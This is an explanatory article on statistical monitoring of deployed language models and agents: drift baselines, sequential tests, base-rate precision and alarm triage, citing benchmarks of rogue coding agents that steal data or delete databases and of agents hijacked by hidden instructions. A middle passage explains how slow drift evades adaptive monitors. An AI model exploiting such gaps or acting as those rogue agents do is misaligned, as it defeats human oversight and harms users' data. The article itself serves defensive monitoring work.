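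The chart needs an accurate baseline. If the staff set the baseline at 92% when the true mean is 91.5%, the chart registers a half-point fall that never happened and raises a false alarm about every 38 days. The chart also needs daily results that are nearly independent. If half of each day's deviation carries over to the next, the sum of many deviations has three times the variance it would otherwise have, and ordinary fluctuations reach the limit much sooner. The staff can allow for this carryover by setting the limit from a long run of past data, with the days kept in order.

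### Tests that stay valid however often someone looks

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* treats the moment of an alarm as a *stopping time*, a time chosen by a rule that uses only the data seen so far. An ordinary test assumes that the sample size was fixed in advance, so an operator who checks every day and stops at the first striking result will get more false alarms than the test's stated error rate. The paper therefore recommends *anytime-valid* methods, whose guarantees hold no matter when the operator stops. It also warns that interactions with a language model depend on one another, because users adapt to earlier answers. The paper contains no experiments, but others have tested methods of this kind.

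Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, limit the chance that a monitor *ever* raises a false alarm, however long it runs. Their method follows the *running risk*, which is the model's average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on the running risk > upper bound on the original risk + tolerance.

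The lower bound holds at all steps simultaneously with a chosen probability, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the chance that either bound fails.

Human labels are expensive, so the method combines a few of them with many labels from another model, which acts as a judge. In its simplest form,

estimated risk = judge's error rate on unlabelled answers + (human error rate − judge's error rate on labelled answers).

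Suppose the judge marks 10% of 1,000 new answers as wrong. On another 50 answers, the judge marks 12% as wrong and people mark 16%. The estimated error rate is 10% + (16% − 12%) = 14%. The term in brackets corrects the judge's bias, so a poor judge makes the estimate noisier but not wrong on average. The full method also gives the judge less weight when its recent labels have agreed poorly with human labels.

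The guarantee requires a bounded measure of error, independent samples and some true labels in every round. It needs no assumption about how the inputs change or how accurate the judge is.

In one test, a small Qwen model answered exam questions that became harder from step 200. Each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled answers, which a judge labelled. The running risk passed the tolerance at about step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, and a method that used only the true labels did so at about step 530, so the judge's labels shortened the delay from about 250 steps to 220. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm came at about step 450. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, which many operators would find too high.

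Tracking the running average since the start adds a further delay. If a model's error rate is 10% for 200 days and then jumps to 20%, that average takes another 200 days to reach 15%. The method is therefore better suited to detecting lasting deterioration than faults that need a quick response.

Both CUSUM and this method need someone to choose in advance what to measure. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid this by treating monitoring as a series of bets. Before each new output arrives, the monitor picks a feature that it expects to have become more common, such as a mention of prices. The return on the bet is

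r = score of the new output on that feature − average score in a calibration set of normal outputs,

and the monitor's wealth M changes by the rule

M now = (1 + M before) × (1 + λr),

where λ is the size of the bet. Suppose 20% of normal outputs mention prices and λ is 0.5. A new output that mentions prices multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and any other multiplies it by 0.9. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the bets gain nothing on average. If 60% of outputs now mention prices, the average multiplier is 1.2 and the wealth grows quickly.

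The guarantee holds because the rule adds one unit of wealth for each output. If nothing has changed, the monitor's average wealth when it stops can't exceed the average number of outputs it has checked. A monitor that stops only when its wealth reaches 1,000 will therefore check at least 1,000 outputs, on average, before a false alarm. This is true even if the monitor picks a new feature every time, as long as it doesn't use the calibration set to choose the feature.

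The guarantee is approximate because the calibration average is an estimate, but it held in experiments with as few as 30 calibration examples. It is also weaker than a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. If false alarms are equally likely at every output and occur once in 1,000 outputs on average, the chance of at least one in the first 1,000 is about 63%. Across the three datasets, monitors that learned what to look for detected changes faster than monitors with fixed scores.

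### Moving and frozen baselines

A harmless change can also set off these methods. As users bring different tasks to a model, its average behaviour moves away from the original baseline, and a monitor that still uses that baseline will keep raising alarms. An *adaptive baseline* avoids this by updating with recent data.

Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, uses an exponentially weighted moving average:

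new baseline = λ × today's score + (1 − λ) × old baseline.

The default weight λ is 0.25, so each new score makes up a quarter of the updated baseline. The monitor raises an alarm when the score differs from the updated baseline by more than a chosen number of recent standard deviations. A second test checks for unusual combinations of scores, such as a rise in speed together with a fall in safety.

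In simulations where agents drifted from their goals, Shukla's method detected the drift in 5.6 seconds with 0.9% false positives, compared with 12.3 seconds and 4.5% for fixed thresholds. These figures are averages over ten runs by a single author. The paper also reports detecting anomalies 2.3 to 3.9 seconds faster than fixed thresholds across anomaly types, which is inconsistent with the 6.7-second difference in the goal-drift results. A test that lasts seconds also can't show what happens when behaviour worsens over months.

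The moving average absorbs that kind of change. Suppose the refusal rate falls by 0.2 points a week, and the monitor raises an alarm at a distance of 2.3 points. Without noise, the series looks like this:

| Week | Refusal rate | Moving baseline | Distance from moving baseline | Distance from frozen baseline (92%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.8% | 91.95% | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 91.0% | 91.46% | 0.46 | 1.0 |
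| 10 | 90.0% | 90.57% | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 88.0% | 88.60% | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 86.0% | 86.60% | 0.60 | 6.0 |

The distance from the moving baseline levels off at 0.6 points, no matter how long the fall continues. A frozen baseline would trigger an alarm in week 12.

A sudden fault also becomes harder to detect as the moving baseline adjusts to it. If the rate drops by six points at once and stays there, its distance from the baseline is 4.5 points in the first week, then 3.4, 2.5 and 1.9 in the following weeks. The alarms stop after three weeks, although nobody has fixed the fault.

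Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026, *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*) simulated both sides of this trade-off with five agents that exchanged answers to questions, some of whose answers changed over time. A monitor with a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms as the agents learned the new answers, while an adaptive monitor with a baseline drawn from the last 200 steps mostly did not. The researchers then made one agent give useless replies increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. The adaptive monitor caught this change when it happened over 10 steps but mostly missed it over 800. The slow change also left the other agents less accurate than the fast one did.

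One paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently slow attack can always evade a type of adaptive monitor whose baseline moves over time. Using CUSUM doesn't solve the problem if its baseline also moves. The paper conjectures that no monitor can both accept all legitimate change and catch every slow attack, but this remains unproven. One of the paper's assumptions, that normal scores are independent and stable, did not hold in its own simulation.

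The practical remedy is to keep a frozen baseline beside the moving one. The moving baseline detects sudden changes, and the frozen one limits how far behaviour can drift in total without raising an alarm. The frozen comparison will also flag some harmless drift, so a person has to decide whether the change behind each alarm is acceptable. Holding each task's share constant, or using fixed probes, reduces the number of harmless changes that person has to review.

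If the drift is acceptable, the operator can freeze a new baseline but should keep the original. Without the original for comparison, five separately approved two-point falls would lower the refusal rate by ten points without anyone having approved the total drop.

### When real faults are rare

Even a monitor with few errors can raise mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Let *recall* be the share of real faults that the monitor catches, and *prevalence* the share of all cases that are real faults. In a large number of cases, the monitor raises true alarms in a share recall × prevalence and false alarms in a share false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence). The share of alarms that are real, called *precision*, is therefore

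precision = recall × prevalence / [recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)].

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on runs by coding agents. In some runs the agent went rogue, for example by stealing data or deleting a database. The best monitor overall was a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini, which checked each step before the agent carried it out. It caught 95.4% of 108 rogue runs and raised false alarms on 5.6% of 108 clean ones. The table applies these rates to 100,000 runs.

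| Prevalence | Rogue runs caught | Clean runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 7,727 | 5,146 | 60% |
| 1% | 954 | 5,544 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 5,594 | 1.7% |

The first prevalence comes from StepShield's larger test set, and the other two are hypothetical. At a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers would read about 59 false alarms for every real one. The TraceAegis monitor flagged about 10 of 300 normal clinic runs, so at the same prevalence, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real.

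The 60% precision is uncertain because the 5.6% false-alarm rate comes from only six false alarms. The true rate could be from about 2.6% to 11.6%, which would put the precision between 76% and 42%. Language models wrote the runs, basing them on 127 incident patterns, so real logs may be harder to judge.

The judge checks every step, so longer runs produce more false alarms. Runs in StepShield averaged about 13 steps. At the same false-alarm rate per step, a clean run of 100 steps would have about a 36% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the steps are independent.

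At a prevalence of 0.1%, the judge would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be real. Confirming that rate would take about 3,000 clean runs.

Recall also doesn't measure whether an alarm comes in time. The judge flagged 89% of the rogue runs it caught at the first rogue step or within the next three. A monitor with 847 fixed patterns caught 86% of rogue runs but flagged only 23% of those in the same window, about what random timing would produce. Most of its alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong.

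### New tools and new benchmarks

Most published tests of agent monitors contain a far higher share of attacks than an operator would expect to see. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. They then tested several detectors of agents hijacked by hidden instructions, the kind of attack used in Gao's AgentDojo test.

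One simple classifier used tool names and behaviour, such as the length of a run. It had an AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, or 12 false alarms for every true one. This precision fell to 3.9% when all the harmless sessions were designed to be hard to classify, and rose to 11.7% when none were. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless sessions.

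The researchers next hid the names of familiar tools, to imitate an agent that has received new ones.

| Detector | AUC, all tools known | AUC, no tools known | False alarms, all tools known | False alarms, no tools known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Tool names and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Neural network reading the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

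The detector that performed best on familiar tools performed worst on unfamiliar ones. The change was gradual as the share of calls to unknown tools rose, and the detectors that used tool names had lost their advantage by the time that share reached about half. The network represents every unknown tool with the same input, which was absent from training, so its response to that input was essentially arbitrary.

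Hiding a fifth of the tool names during training largely fixed this. The network's false-alarm rate then stayed between 5% and 7% regardless of how many tools were unknown, and its AUC fell only to 0.794. An operator who gives an agent new tools should still check the monitor's threshold, because another detector's threshold failed in new domains even though that detector had no untrained inputs.

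Transfer between benchmarks was worse. Every detector trained on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic runs, performed at chance on AgentDojo, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.52. A detector that reads the full text reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo, but it had mostly learned to recognise the benchmark, since five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones.

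AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for having a language model judge whether each action serves a goal the user did not set, was the only monitor that transferred. It was not trained on either benchmark and reached an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. But at a 2% attack rate, only 9.6% of its alarms would be correct with Llama 3.3 70B. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, that share was 32% on AgentDojo but 5.4% on AgentDrift.

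Abbasi and colleagues tested transfer in only one direction between one pair of benchmarks. The benchmarks differ in several ways, so they can't tell which difference caused the failure. AgentDojo also supplied only 392 harmless runs. The results still give operators good reason to test any monitor on their own traffic before relying on it.

### How many alarms people can review

An alarm that nobody reads has the same effect as a missed fault. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day, ten of them rogue, and five reviewers who can check 36 alarms each, or 180 in total. The StepShield judge would raise about 569 alarms a day. If the reviewers pick alarms at random, they will find only about three of the ten rogue runs, reducing the system's recall from 95% to about 30%.

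The company can raise the threshold until the monitor flags about 1.8% of runs, which is as many as the reviewers can check. But keeping the number of alarms constant doesn't mean the monitor will still catch as many attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled runs to reset thresholds on new domains and restore the old alarm rate, the sequence network caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

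A second monitor can check the first one's alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, the 569 alarms fall to about 65, of which nearly nine are real. This assumes the two monitors make independent errors, which is doubtful if both are language models. A weak first stage can also make two monitors perform worse than one. Felicia and colleagues used their pattern-based monitor to decide the cases it was confident about and sent only the rest to the judge. The combination caught 75.9% of rogue runs and flagged 44.4% of clean ones, much worse than the judge alone.

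Reviewers can then rank the remaining alarms by expected harm, which is the probability that an alarm is real multiplied by the damage if it is. A 5% chance that an agent is deleting customer records should come before a 50% chance that it has misformatted a report. When a score combines several measures, as Shukla's does, each measure's contribution can show whether an alarm mainly concerns safety, cost or something else. Reviewers should also read a few randomly chosen low-ranked alarms to check for real faults that were ranked too low.

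Many alarms may share one cause. If an update changes the format of a tool's results, hundreds of ordinary runs may look unusual within an hour. Grouping alarms by tool, model version, server and time lets reviewers investigate the update once. They should be careful about dismissing the whole group, because even if 20 alarms chosen at random are all harmless, up to 14% of the rest could still be real. Alarms that involve a forbidden action need separate review. A sudden rise in the number of alarms is also evidence of a change, so the operator can run a CUSUM on the daily count.

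A language model can help find the shared cause. In one version of the betting method, the model proposes yes-or-no questions that might separate recent outputs from earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues tried this on clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, before and after a known model update. The answers showed that doctors needed to restructure the drafts or remove unnecessary content less often after the update, which matched the doctors' own feedback. The hospital's AI team found these explanations more useful than an unexplained alarm, although a monitor that compared numerical summaries of the text detected the update faster. The researchers warn that the model may name something that merely changed at the same time as the real cause, so an expert still has to check the explanation.
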